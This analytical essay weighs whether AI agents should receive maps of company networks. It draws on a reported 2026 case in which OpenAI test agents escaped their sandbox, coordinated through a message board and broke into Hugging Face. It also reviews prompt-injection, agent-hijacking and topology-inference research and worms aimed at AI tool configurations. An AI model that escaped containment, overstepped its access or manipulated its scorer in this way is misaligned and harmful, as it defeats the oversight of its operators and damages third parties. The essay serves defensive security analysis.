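The agents kept mapping the network, and on the morning of 12 July they began charting Hugging Face's production databases. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that they also searched the company's staff chat on Slack for information about their evaluation. Its investigators decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and data that the agents had left on public websites, including a script that scanned Hugging Face's internal network. Like human intruders, the agents surveyed the systems directly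 and also read what the staff had written about them.

### How much of the attack was reconnaissance

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from 17,613 logged actions. The daily counts that noze gives add up to that total.

| Day | Main activity | Actions | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up a base | 3,779 | 21.5% |
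| 10 July | Reconnaissance | 1,135 | 6.4% |
| 11 July | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters | 7,677 | 43.6% |
| 12 July | Internal network, stolen credentials and source code | 3,892 | 22.1% |
| 13 July | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up | 1,130 | 6.4% |

The 6% figure for reconnaissance leaves out some of the agents' exploring, so a map might have saved them more than 6% of their effort. The labels describe whole days, so when the agents listed the 54 clusters on the night of 11 July and charted the databases on the 12th, that work counted towards other rows. The log also comes from an outside machine that the agents used as a base, so it omits the exploring they did inside OpenAI's network.

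Two other details suggest that the true share was much larger. Hugging Face found that most of the actions went nowhere, and that the agents tested many paths that failed. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (Hatagale) counts only 56 actions that copied data out, about 0.3% of the total. Most of the rest were attempts to find a way through or to open it, and these are hard to separate. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent was mapping out what it could do. Whenever it sent the cloud service a destructive command, it asked the service only to simulate the result. Simulated commands are a way to learn what a stolen account may do, which is part of a credential map, though they look like an attack in a log.

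Nobody has sorted the failed attempts by cause, so the log can't show how many of them a true map would have prevented.

### What the exploring gave away

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the break-in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep in the research network. In a port sweep, a program contacts many addresses to learn which services answer.

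The responders properly investigated the sweep, traced it to an ExploitGym run, and found that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run, and two weeks later agents were inside Hugging Face.

A second alert followed on 5 July, after heavy agent traffic made the package service fail. This time the responders found that agents had administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and rebuilt it without the shared login. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the message board or what the agents' communication with each other meant. Nobody had dealt with the reason the agents were exploring, and the impossible tasks were still in the benchmark when testing resumed.

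Hugging Face's defenders had warnings too. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its software flagged the attack by connecting signals from different systems. According to noze, however, the alerts did not get the priority they should have had during the attack. The amount of exploring may have made the alerts harder to prioritize, since Hugging Face says that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. An intruder that explores at this scale gives defenders more to notice but also more to sort through.

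Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI didn't learn they were its own until 20 July, after a new alert about its systems led its staff to some Hugging Face credentials. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection only when it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

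### Did the missing map protect anything?

The agents knew nothing about the inside of Hugging Face's network on 10 July, and by early on the 12th they had administrative access to several of its clusters. This is strong evidence against relying on an intruder's ignorance, but weaker evidence that ignorance made no difference, because the agents had advantages that most intruders lack, including hundreds of helpers, large budgets and no filters on what they could attempt. They also came across ordinary security mistakes that, according to Hugging Face, a capable human could have exploited. If the stolen account had given access to only one cluster, the list of 54 would mostly have shown the agents places they could not enter with it.

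The other reading is that the missing map gave the defenders time and warnings, and the case for it is stronger on warnings than on time. OpenAI's rebuild took away the agents' notes and their shared login, yet an agent had reached an outside website by just after midnight on 8 July, hours after the first of the new runs that Wijk and colleagues studied. Agents got into Hugging Face about three days later, but they spent much of that time on other projects, so the delay doesn't measure how long they took to find their way.

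The port-sweep alert, by contrast, came 14 days before the break-in and identified both the evaluation and the service that mattered. Agents with an accurate map might never have set it off, though they might have swept the network anyway to check the map. The alert of 5 July came from heavy traffic, which a map would not necessarily have reduced.

Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough, because agents in later runs could have started again, as they did after the rebuild. OpenAI would also have had to ask why agents in a closed exercise were surveying its network, fix the tasks that led them to do it, and close the route through the package service. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it has since reduced what its research agents can reach. It also calculates that its current system for monitoring agents' written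 reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system looks for signs of misbehaviour in what an agent writes, so it could also catch an agent that has a map and doesn't need to explore.

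## What can a hijacked agent do with its map?

OpenAI's agents had to build their map during the attack, and one of their port sweeps raised an alert two weeks before they got into Hugging Face. An outsider who hijacks an agent that already has a map can skip much of that work. The agent consults the map as part of its job, so another lookup is unlikely to raise an alarm.

Suppose a customer of Fernley Tools types planted instructions into the delivery notes of an order, and the agent reads them while checking the Orders database. The customer may know nothing about Fernley's network and make a request that would fit any company, such as asking for staff bank details. An agent with no map would have to search for those details on systems it has never used, but an agent with the full map can look up where they are and log in to Payroll.

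The outsider could also have the agent send them the map to use later from somewhere else. The agent would need only a way to send text, such as Mail, not access to Payroll. Or the outsider could have the agent change the map to mislead other agents that haven't been hijacked. Narrowing the agent's access limits what it can do with the map, but doesn't keep the map secret or accurate.

### How often agents follow planted text

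None of this happens unless the agent obeys the planted text. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that read web pages or files and then pass their work to other agents. The reading agent passed on the attacker's instruction in 56% to 94% of attempts. GPT-4o had the lowest rates and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the highest. Both models are old, so these figures are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026.

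More recent agents are still vulnerable, though. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work.

Even a low success rate may not protect a company if outsiders can keep trying. If each attempt independently works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that chance is 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that resists one planted text will probably resist a similar one. But planting text in order forms takes almost no effort, so outsiders can try many times.

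### The Nx packages

In August 2025, attackers tried to use AI tools already on their victims' machines. They targeted users of Nx, a tool for building software, which is installed about six million times a week. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, Strumpflohner explains that the attackers stole a publishing token and released malicious versions of Nx, which stayed available for four hours. When a developer installed one, it searched the machine for sensitive data, tried to get AI tools such as Claude and Gemini to help, and uploaded the results to a public page on GitHub, the code-hosting service.

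GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked secrets, analysed the uploads. The malicious code had targeted AI tools on 366 machines to get them to write an inventory of valuable files, but only 95 machines (26%) produced one. GitGuardian believes that many tools refused, and some explicitly refused to run commands that looked like credential theft. Other inventories may be missing because the tool wasn't working or nobody had signed in to it.

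The inventory that the attackers wanted the AI tools to make was a small environment map. If a developer had already written one, perhaps in an instruction file that listed where the keys were, the malicious code could have read it without an AI tool. An agent's refusal protects its owner only when the attacker needs the agent to cooperate, and an attacker who can read a map in a plain text file does not need the agent's help to get it.

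Most of the known damage came from credentials, which the malicious code also searched for by itself. GitGuardian found 2,349 different secrets in the uploads, and about half still worked. Two days after the malicious release, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private code repositories public. These repositories contained another 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168 were valid. Some probably contained instruction files too, but GitGuardian didn't count those files.

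### Secrets in agents' files

A stolen map is more useful to an intruder if it includes working secrets, and many files written for agents do. Configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, list the tools an agent may use and how to contact them. If such a file also contains passwords, it shows an intruder both where the tools are and how to log in to them. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in the MCP configuration files it studied, and noted that the setup instructions for these tools often recommend putting credentials there.

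Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026*, which summarises the same research, reports that these files were on public GitHub pages in 2025 and that 8.8% of the secrets, about 2,100, were confirmed as valid when GitGuardian found them. The true number of valid secrets is probably higher, because automatic checks can't determine whether a private key or an ordinary password still works.

A hijacked agent inside a company may find more secrets, because GitGuardian reports that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets written into the code. A later worm (malicious software that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud 2 collected secrets from 6,943 machines, more than half of them automated build servers. SC Media reports that the worm collected 33,185 different secrets, of which 3,760 still worked when GitGuardian checked. About 30% of the machines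 held more than ten secrets, and 5% held more than a hundred.

Some attackers now look for agents' files specifically. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes an October 2026 variant that targeted Claude configuration files as well as cloud credentials. Moving the secrets to a credential broker would make a stolen configuration file much less useful, but the thief would still learn which tools the agent uses.

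### Copying a map without breaking in

An outsider may learn about an agent's surroundings without stealing a file, because some agents will describe them to anyone who asks. Liang and colleagues questioned several groups of agents through the public interface and worked out which agents were in each group and which passed work to which. Their reconstructions scored 0.94 on average, where 1 is perfect. All the agents tested ran on GPT-4o, and a newer model might reveal less.

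A supplier can also request such information. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December a developer made routine queries with Alibaba Cloud's official tool. Some responses contained instructions for his AI agent to provide his login name, the machine's public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and permitted tools. The answers would have described much of the agent's working environment.

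Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would no longer send countermeasures as prompts. The developer did not supply anything, and there is no evidence that any agent did. But the responses apparently came from Alibaba Cloud's own systems, so a filter that trusted text from known suppliers would have let them through.

A map can leak even when the agent behaves as intended, because an agent that uses another company's model sends that company everything in its prompt. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a test by the security company Dragos. Its researchers put decoy credentials and web links into about two million prompts to widely used AI services, and third parties later used some of the decoys. Dragos reported evidence of break-ins at providers and of unauthorised access to customers'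 prompts. Fernley's full map would be more useful to an intruder than a single credential, because it would also show where each login works.

### Hiding among an agent's ordinary actions

An outsider can direct the agent without taking its map, and so act through the agent's own accounts. Defenders may find this hard to notice, judging by SANDWORM_MODE, a worm that researchers disclosed in February 2026. It targeted coding assistants and the automated systems that build and publish software. *Denying the Worm* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike investigated ways to detect 14 of the worm's behaviours. Nine produced some kind of signal, but only two produced one reliable enough to show customers as an alert.

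The worm is hard to detect because coding assistants also run commands, edit configuration files and contact outside services all day. CrowdStrike couldn't distinguish the worm's search of a machine for AI tools from the routine checks that developers' software makes.

This makes hijacked agents more worrying, but it weakens the argument that a map helps an intruder by making a risky search unnecessary. A hijacked coding agent may be able to search a developer's machine without anyone noticing, in which case a map would save time but not do much to reduce the risk of being caught. A map should matter more for an agent with a narrow routine, such as the one that works on Fernley's reports, because failed logins to unfamiliar systems would stand out.

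Sometimes a hijacked agent's permissions matter more than the map or the searching. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) describes research by the security company Zenity on AWS's platform for running agents. The researchers hijacked one publicly accessible agent and could then compromise every other agent on the platform in the same customer account and region. They could read private conversations, take stored credentials and change the agents' long-term memory. The platform's default settings gave each agent broad permission to read, change and delete the others.

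### What the layout of a group of agents is worth

Companies often divide work among several agents, and the one that reads web pages may not be the one that can delete files. Planted text then has to stay intact as it passes from agent to agent. Liang and colleagues found that two existing attacks, which had worked on single agents in 37% to 77% of attempts, never caused a harmful action when tried against groups of agents.

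The researchers then developed an attack that works out the group's layout and uses it to plan. They tested it on three multi-agent systems, each arranged in five ways and run with three models. It achieved the attacker's goal in 40% to 78% of attempts, depending on the set-up. It also worked in 17 of 20 scenarios on two widely used applications, one for financial trading and one for research.

To measure how much the layout helped the attacker, they ran the attack without it. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, averaged over the three systems, for harmful goals such as deleting files or overwriting important settings. In the middle column, the attacker knew the layout but planned more simply.

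| Arrangement of the agents | Layout known, full planning | Layout known, simpler planning | Layout unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| Chain | 41% | 38% | 3% |
| Star | 52% | 34% | 7% |
| Mesh (many cross-connections) | 46% | 14% | 3% |
| Ring | 44% | 45% | 5% |

The other two models gave similar results. Harmful goals succeeded in 42% to 72% of attempts when the agents had the layout, but in 8% or fewer in nearly every set-up without it. Removing the layout had less effect on harmless diversions, such as making the agents inspect an unrelated file, which still succeeded in 14% to 24% of attempts in most set-ups.

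This effect is much larger than that of hiding the map services from Incalmo, which lost between one and five networks out of ten. One likely reason is that Incalmo's planner could explore and try again, whereas planted text fails if it gets lost between agents. But the comparison probably overstates the value of the layout, because the attacker without it also lost everything that depended on it and fell back on spreading the same instruction as widely as possible. An attacker who guessed a common arrangement might have done better.

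A hijacked agent's influence also depends on its position in the network. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds while one of them insisted on a wrong answer. They measured the attacker's success by how many honest agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. Averaged over six models, the success rate was 0.65 when the attacker was at the hub of a star, where every message goes through it. The rate was 0.33 in a fully connected group and 0.24 when the attacker was at a leaf of the star, where it could talk only to the hub.

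The researchers explain this order with a model that sociologists use to study how opinions spread. Each honest agent settles on a mixture of its neighbours' opinions, with weight ψ, and its own first opinion, with weight 1 − ψ. Suppose ψ is one half and the agents pay equal attention to all their neighbours. If the attacker is the hub, the five others hear nobody else, so each moves halfway to its view. The attacker's share of the group's average opinion is then

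(1 + 5 × ½) / 6 ≈ 58%.

The same model gives the attacker a 31% share in a fully connected group and 23% at a leaf. These shares include the attacker's own opinion, so they don't predict the success rates, but Abedini and colleagues prove that their order is the same for any ψ between 0 and 1.

The attacker in this experiment didn't know the layout, so the results measure the value of a good position, not of a map. They still suggest how much a map might help an outsider choose which agent to hijack. If all six agents in the star were equally easy to hijack, choosing one at random would give an average success rate of about 0.31, and choosing the hub would give 0.65. In the fully connected group, every position is the same, so a map wouldn't help with the choice. The attack tested, persuading agents to give a wrong answer, is also much less harmful than deleting files.

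Both experiments concern how agents are arranged, which is only a small part of what an environment map can contain. Neither compares the damage the same hijacked agent does with and without a map of a company's systems. The documented attacks can't provide this comparison either, because nobody can rerun them without the map.

### Falsifying the map

A false map can do harm even after the company has dealt with the hijacked agent. Suppose the agent at Fernley changes one line of the map, replacing the address for backup copies with the outsider's. The next agent that Fernley asks to back up Customers then sends the data to the outsider. This second agent isn't hijacked and uses only the access its task requires, so least privilege wouldn't prevent the theft.

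The SANDWORM_MODE malware edited the configuration files of several AI assistants, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, to list a malicious program as a trusted source of tools. That program then instructed the assistants to read credentials and send them out without telling the user. An assistant that checked its list of tools would find the false entry among the ones its owner had chosen.

Other worms have copied themselves into files that developers share. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes one called Miasma, which used seven kinds of configuration file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. Some of these files can run commands as soon as a developer opens the project's folder. In August 2026, a version of Shai-Hulud infected more than 440 software packages. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) found that five days later, five GitHub repositories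 were still distributing infected settings files for Claude Code and another code editor. Anyone who copied one of those projects would have received the infected files.

The planted entries in these cases ran code or gave instructions, and none is known to have misdescribed a company's network. But an attacker who can edit an agent's configuration can often edit its instruction file too. A false description would be harder to spot than a malicious command, because a security scanner can look for suspicious code but can't detect that Fernley's backups have never gone to the address on the map. Fernley would need to keep a record of who changed each entry, or stop agents from changing the map without a person's approval.

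## Does withholding the map make a capable agent safer?

If Fernley never gave its agent a map, an outsider would have no map to steal or falsify. The agent might then finish fewer jobs, and a hijacker would have to find Payroll without help. Cryptographers and military planners have long asked how much protection an enemy's ignorance gives, and the two fields have usually reached different answers.

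### Assuming the enemy knows the system

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design. The mathematician Claude Shannon restated this in 1949 as the assumption that the enemy knows the system. Only the key has to stay secret. Users can change a key in minutes, but the design is slow to replace, and too many people know it for it to stay hidden.

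A network's layout is more like the design than the key. Staff, suppliers and former employees all know parts of it. Fernley can easily change the Payroll password whenever somebody leaves, but it can't rearrange its eight systems. By Kerckhoffs's reasoning, Fernley should set its access controls as if every intruder already had the topology map.

Handing out the layout can still do harm. The law professor Peter Swire (2001) notes in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* that if mathematicians ever broke RSA, a widely used cipher whose design is public, hiding how people encrypt their messages would become more important again. Few company networks are as strong as a good cipher. In the one that Dunagan and colleagues studied, an intruder who started from almost any machine could have taken over more than 1,000 others. Hiding the layout of such a network gives some protection,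 but mainly because the company has left so many routes open.

AI agents weaken the case for withholding a map because they can explore with so little effort. OpenAI's agents had no map of Hugging Face in July 2026 and still got administrative access to several of its clusters. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months. She was talking about actual security barriers, and if an agent can get past those, the lack of a map probably won't delay it for long.

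### Working out a layout from conversation

An agent can sometimes learn how its surroundings are arranged without searching, just from the messages it receives. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Web Weaver* on groups of AI agents that solve problems together. Their attacker controls one ordinary agent and tries to work out which agents message each other.

Each agent's role affects how it writes, so the researchers trained a program to recognise the sender of a message from the text alone. This shows the attacker which agents are its own agent's neighbours. To find the other links, the attacker can use an active method, getting other agents to pass on their conversations, or a passive one, in which it asks for nothing and a second program, trained on known layouts, predicts the most plausible links.

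The scores below combine the share of real links the attacker found with the share of its reported links that were real. A perfect score is 1.

| What the agents discussed | Links found, active | Score, active | Links found, passive | Score, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 77% | 0.87 | 75% | 0.79 |
| School mathematics | 97% | 0.98 | 78% | 0.81 |
| Factual statements | 100% | 1.00 | 79% | 0.81 |
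| Stereotypes | 100% | 1.00 | 79% | 0.82 |

The active version reported no false links, while 15% to 17% of the passive version's reported links did not exist. An older method, which asked agents who their neighbours were, failed almost completely once a filter removed that information. The filter didn't stop WebWeaver, so hiding the agents' names is not enough to hide the layout.

However, the attacker already knew which agents were in the group and had sample conversations from a group it ran itself. The groups had at most 20 agents, all running on small open models, and Xiong and colleagues did not test any live system. The passive scores are also hard to judge without knowing how many links existed. If half of all pairs were linked, an attacker who guessed that every pair was linked would score 0.67.

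A company's network is also a different kind of layout. Fernley's agent won't learn from a message that Backup connects to Payroll unless somebody mentions it. But the agent also reads code that names databases, error messages that name servers, and staff emails about problems with both. It could learn much of the network's topology this way without being given a map.

### When hiding something helps

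Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tried to explain why computer experts say there is no security through obscurity while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. The model compares how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Openness is better when disclosure mostly helps defenders, as with open-source software, and secrecy is better when it mostly helps attackers, as with the defences of a military base. An agent's map may help both sides a lot, in which case the answer depends on the size of each effect. The model can't settle that because it only ranks the effects as high or low, as Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) pointed out.

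Swire's account of how secrecy loses its effect is more useful here. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but not one who has seen it before or heard about it from a friend. Hiding something therefore works best if attackers come only once, learn little and don't share what they learn. OpenAI's agents shared a message board, which made them close to the worst case for this kind of defense.

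Swire argued that attackers can't always get repeated access, for instance when the software runs on someone else's machine. The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) answered that Swire was confusing studying a program for flaws, which an attacker can do at home as often as they like, with attacking a live system. Nobody can buy a copy of Fernley's network to practise on, so an outsider has to explore its layout on Fernley's own live machines, where each attempt takes time and might set off an alarm. Aitel's distinction therefore makes hiding a network's layout look more sensible than hiding a program's design.

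Aitel also complained that Swire hadn't defined "effective" or offered anything that others could test. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* later provided some evidence on a related question by comparing software flaws that were fully disclosed to the public with flaws whose details went to a limited audience. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, so withholding information can slow attackers down, even for software. Giving a map to one agent should have a much smaller effect, though, because a published flaw helps many attackers against many companies at once.

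The best reason to withhold a map is probably that searching leaves traces. An intruder who has to search Fernley's network leaves failed logins that somebody could notice. But an honest agent without a map also has to search, and its searches can look much like a hijacker's.

As an invented example, suppose that hijackers take over 10 of an agent's 10,000 sessions, and that an alarm goes off whenever the agent contacts an unfamiliar system. Without a map, 2,000 honest sessions and 9 hijacked ones might set it off. With a map, 50 honest sessions and 5 hijacked ones might. Fernley's staff would catch more hijackers without the map, but only if they were willing to check 2,009 alerts instead of 55. Checking an alert also doesn't guarantee that staff will stop the agent. OpenAI's staff investigated a port sweep in June and then let the run continue.

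### Rules that guard maps and rules that require them

Electricity companies in North America have to protect their network diagrams under standards from NERC, an industry body, which the energy regulator FERC approves in the United States. The standards cover information that someone could use to break into the grid's control systems or threaten them. NERC (2023) lists network topology and collections of network addresses as examples, but excludes a single address without context. An environment map is also a collection of this kind, so it can be sensitive even if each address in it is harmless alone.

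Engineers can still see the diagrams. Industrial Cyber's *NERC seeks approval for proposed reliability standards CIP-004-7, CIP-011-3* describes a requirement for companies to authorise, verify and revoke access to protected information. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved a revised definition of that information and eleven updated standards, mainly to let companies make more use of virtual machines. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026), the changes take effect on 1 April 2028. Until then, the existing definition, which lists topology, applies to any company that doesn't adopt the new rules early.

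Companies that handle card payments, by contrast, must have a map. PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (version 4.0.1, 2024) requires an accurate diagram of all connections between the systems that handle card data and other networks. According to the standard's guidance, reproduced by G5 Cybersecurity, a company without a current diagram may overlook a connection and leave it unsecured. Assessors also use the diagram to check that nobody can reach stored card data directly from an untrusted network. But the standard allows only authorised parties to see internal addresses and routing information, so that hackers can't use them to break in.

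In practice the two sets of rules are similar, because both let defenders use a map and try to keep it from everyone else. That works if a company can tell the two groups apart. Swire argues that secrecy suits the military partly because it can do so. But a hijacked agent belongs to both groups, and Fernley can confirm that its own agent is asking for the map, but not that the agent is still working for Fernley.

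### One session or many months

An outsider who hijacks an agent may control it for only one short session. The customer who plants text in Fernley's delivery notes has to write it in advance and may never find out why it failed, so hiding the layout should work well here. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, attackers who didn't know how a group of agents was arranged rarely achieved a harmful goal.

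Hiding the map works less well if the outsider can keep attacking the agent. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports on a public contest in which people attacked 50 agents. They got every agent to break its rules, on average once every 25 chats, and between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models. Gray Swan, a security startup that runs such contests, describes a later one in *Latest News*, with 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which "no model came out clean". The participants were trying hard, so an ordinary agent will meet fewer attacks, but a determined outsider could use each successful attack to learn a little more of the layout.

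A misaligned agent can simply wait. Suppose a company has 300 systems and the agent's work each day involves four of them, chosen at random. After n days, the share it has seen is, on average,

1 − (1 − 4/300)ⁿ.

That is about 1% after one day, 49% after 50 days and 97% after 250 days, or roughly a working year. Real tasks use the same systems repeatedly, so the agent would see less of the network than this, but it would get to know the busiest parts well. This learning wouldn't leave a suspicious trace, because it all happens during assigned tasks.

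This assumes that the agent remembers what it has seen. An agent that starts every session afresh has to learn its environment again each time unless it can leave notes, as OpenAI's agents did. If a company withholds its map but lets the agent keep notes, the agent may write its own map.

Withholding a map from a misaligned agent therefore protects the company most at the beginning and less every month, while the lack of a map may continue to make the agent's work worse. A misaligned agent might do more total damage than a hijacked one, but after a year little of that damage would be due to the map.

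Keeping the monitoring secret should help the defender for longer than keeping the map secret. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which a trespasser can walk past many times without learning where it is. In Ferguson-Walter's pilot study, the professional testers avoided detection only after the researchers gave them the decoy system's user guide. So Fernley has a better reason to hide how it monitors the agent than to hide which server holds the stock figures.

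But hiding the monitoring can backfire. OpenAI's agents guessed wrongly how OpenAI would check their work, and they seem to have broken into Hugging Face partly to find out more. Cotra told Axios she was surprised by "how obsessively" the agents thought about the scorer. Fernley could truthfully tell its agent that staff check its work without saying how.

### A break-even sum

A map is worth giving to an agent when the value it adds to the work is greater than the damage it can be expected to add. For a single task, the condition is

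V × Δs > q × ΔD.

V is the value of a finished task, and Δs is how much the map raises the chance of finishing it. q is the chance of misuse during the task, by an outsider or by the agent itself, and ΔD is the extra damage the map makes possible if misuse happens.

The figures in this example are invented. A finished task is worth $200 to Fernley. The task map raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, so it is worth $10 per task. That increase is about as large as the one from maps in the WebArena test. The full map raises the rate by 6 points and is worth $12 per task. Adding logins doesn't raise it further, because the agent can already open the systems it needs.

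| Map | Added value per task | Added damage if misused | Break-even chance of misuse | Net value if the chance is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task map | $10 | $2,000 | 1 in 200 | $9.80 |
| Full map, no logins | $12 | $60,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $6.00 |
| Full map with logins | $12 | $600,000 | 1 in 50,000 | −$48.00 |

At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the full map without logins is better than no map but worse than the task map. Compared with the task map, it adds $2 of value and $5.80 of expected damage. Fernley should therefore compare each map with the next smaller one, not just with no map.

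The sum leaves out accidents, which can change which map is best. The full map shows that Shop depends on Stock, so it might stop the agent from renaming a column and taking the website down. If that accident would otherwise happen once in 1,000 tasks and cost $20,000, preventing it is worth $20 per task. The full map without logins is then the best choice, at $26. But if Fernley gives the agent permission only to read Stock, the accident can't happen whichever map the agent has, and the task map is best again.

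Hijacking and misalignment also need separate values of q and ΔD. Whether an outsider hijacks Fernley's agent has little to do with what happens at another company. But if a model is misaligned, every company that uses it has the problem, perhaps at the same time, and a per-task average doesn't show that. A company that could not survive a $600,000 loss should want a wide margin over the break-even point.

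### Cheating rates as a guide to misuse

The chance of misuse is the hardest number to find. Evaluators count how often models cheat on tests, and a company might be tempted to use that rate instead.

The rate at which a model cheats in tests is a poor estimate of q, because most cheating is nothing like stealing a payroll database. For example, NIST counts it as cheating when an agent solves a test with information it wouldn't have in the real situation, which spoils the test but may do no other harm. Tests for cheating also presumably offer more opportunities to cheat than an ordinary repair job does. If a model cheated in 1% of test runs and Fernley used that rate as q, the task map would appear to add $20 of expected damage for $10 of value, and Fernley would conclude that the agent should have no map at all.

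METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs, and METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 25 incidents.

Cheating rates can also make an agent look safer than it is. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and a model that never cheats might still follow instructions planted in the text it reads. NIST warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

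Changing the model could change the chance of misuse, whatever it is now. Suppose Fernley replaced its agent's model with one ten times as likely to misuse a map, raising the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The task map would still be worth $8 per task, but the full map without logins would go from a gain of $6 to a loss of $48.

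## How can an agent be given only the part of the map it needs?

The logins accounted for most of the harm in Fernley's break-even calculation, and the description of the four extra systems accounted for some. Engineers have published ways to limit both. A company can shorten the map, keep passwords out of it, make the agent ask for each entry, plant false entries, or use the map to close the routes an intruder would follow. There is more evidence about how these designs stop attacks than about how many tasks an agent fails because of them.

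### A map cut down to the task

According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent typically has the same access to every tool, whether or not the current task needs it. No developer sets limits for each task, and the user who types the request may know nothing about security. OpenAI's documentation leaves it to that user to limit access, advising, "Enable only the connectors needed for the current task."

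*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that automates this. A language model writes a short-lived permission, called a lease, for the current task. It draws on the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool descriptions and the state of the running system, and each source can fill in only its own fields of the lease. An ordinary program checks the lease before any action takes effect. The lease can narrow what the user has authorised but never widen it.

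IntentCap produces permissions, but Fernley could choose map entries the same way. The manager names the report in the request, the report's settings list Orders, Stock and Mail, and the agent would receive those four entries.

GitHub already does something similar with the files on a machine. A coding agent needs many of the programs installed on the computer where it runs, so GitHub lets it read most of that computer's files but covers selected folders with empty ones (*Under the hood*, 2026). This limits what the agent can discover as well as what it can change.

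A partial map can hinder the agent's work if the system misjudges what the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) warns that an estimate of the authority a task needs can be too narrow or too broad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that it may be too broad because somebody tampered with the request. That paper recommends counting false denials, where the system refuses something an honest task needed, as well as prevented attacks. It also notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems, so it is largely unknown how many tasks they keep agents from finishing.

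Letting the agent decide how much of the map it needs seems unwise. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

A task map also doesn't stop the agent from passing on the map's contents. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes permission to see information from permission to send it to an outside tool, and an agent can send information by including it in a request. An outsider who hijacked Fernley's agent could still get a description of four systems this way.

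### Recorded lookups

Fernley could instead keep the full map on a separate service and let the agent look up one system at a time. The service would return that system's entry and record the request. Nobody would have to guess beforehand whether the task involved Shop, because the agent could request that entry when it found orders in a strange format.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes this arrangement for the log of an agent's session. Anthropic stores the log outside the model's prompt and lets the model fetch the parts it wants, because it is hard to predict which information later steps will need. The same is true of a map. GitHub's system shows how the recording could work. Its agents call tools through a gateway that logs each call, and GitHub notes that wherever it can observe communication, it can also control it.

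The agents that Feng and colleagues tested searched their maps as files, which is some evidence that a map remains useful when the agent has to look things up. But Incalmo's planners often failed to query the attack graph, and CodeGraph's long answers raised costs. A fair test would give the same agent the same map twice, once in its prompt and once through a lookup service, but nobody seems to have published one.

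The records would help Fernley only if unusual lookups stood out. Suppose one honest task in 20 needs an entry beyond its own four systems, and hijackers take over 10 of 10,000 sessions and make one such lookup in each. Staff would find about 500 honest lookups and 10 hostile ones, so one in 51 would be hostile, compared with about one alert in 223 in the earlier example of an agent without a map. The records would also show which system was looked up, so staff could start with any report-repair job that asked about Payroll.

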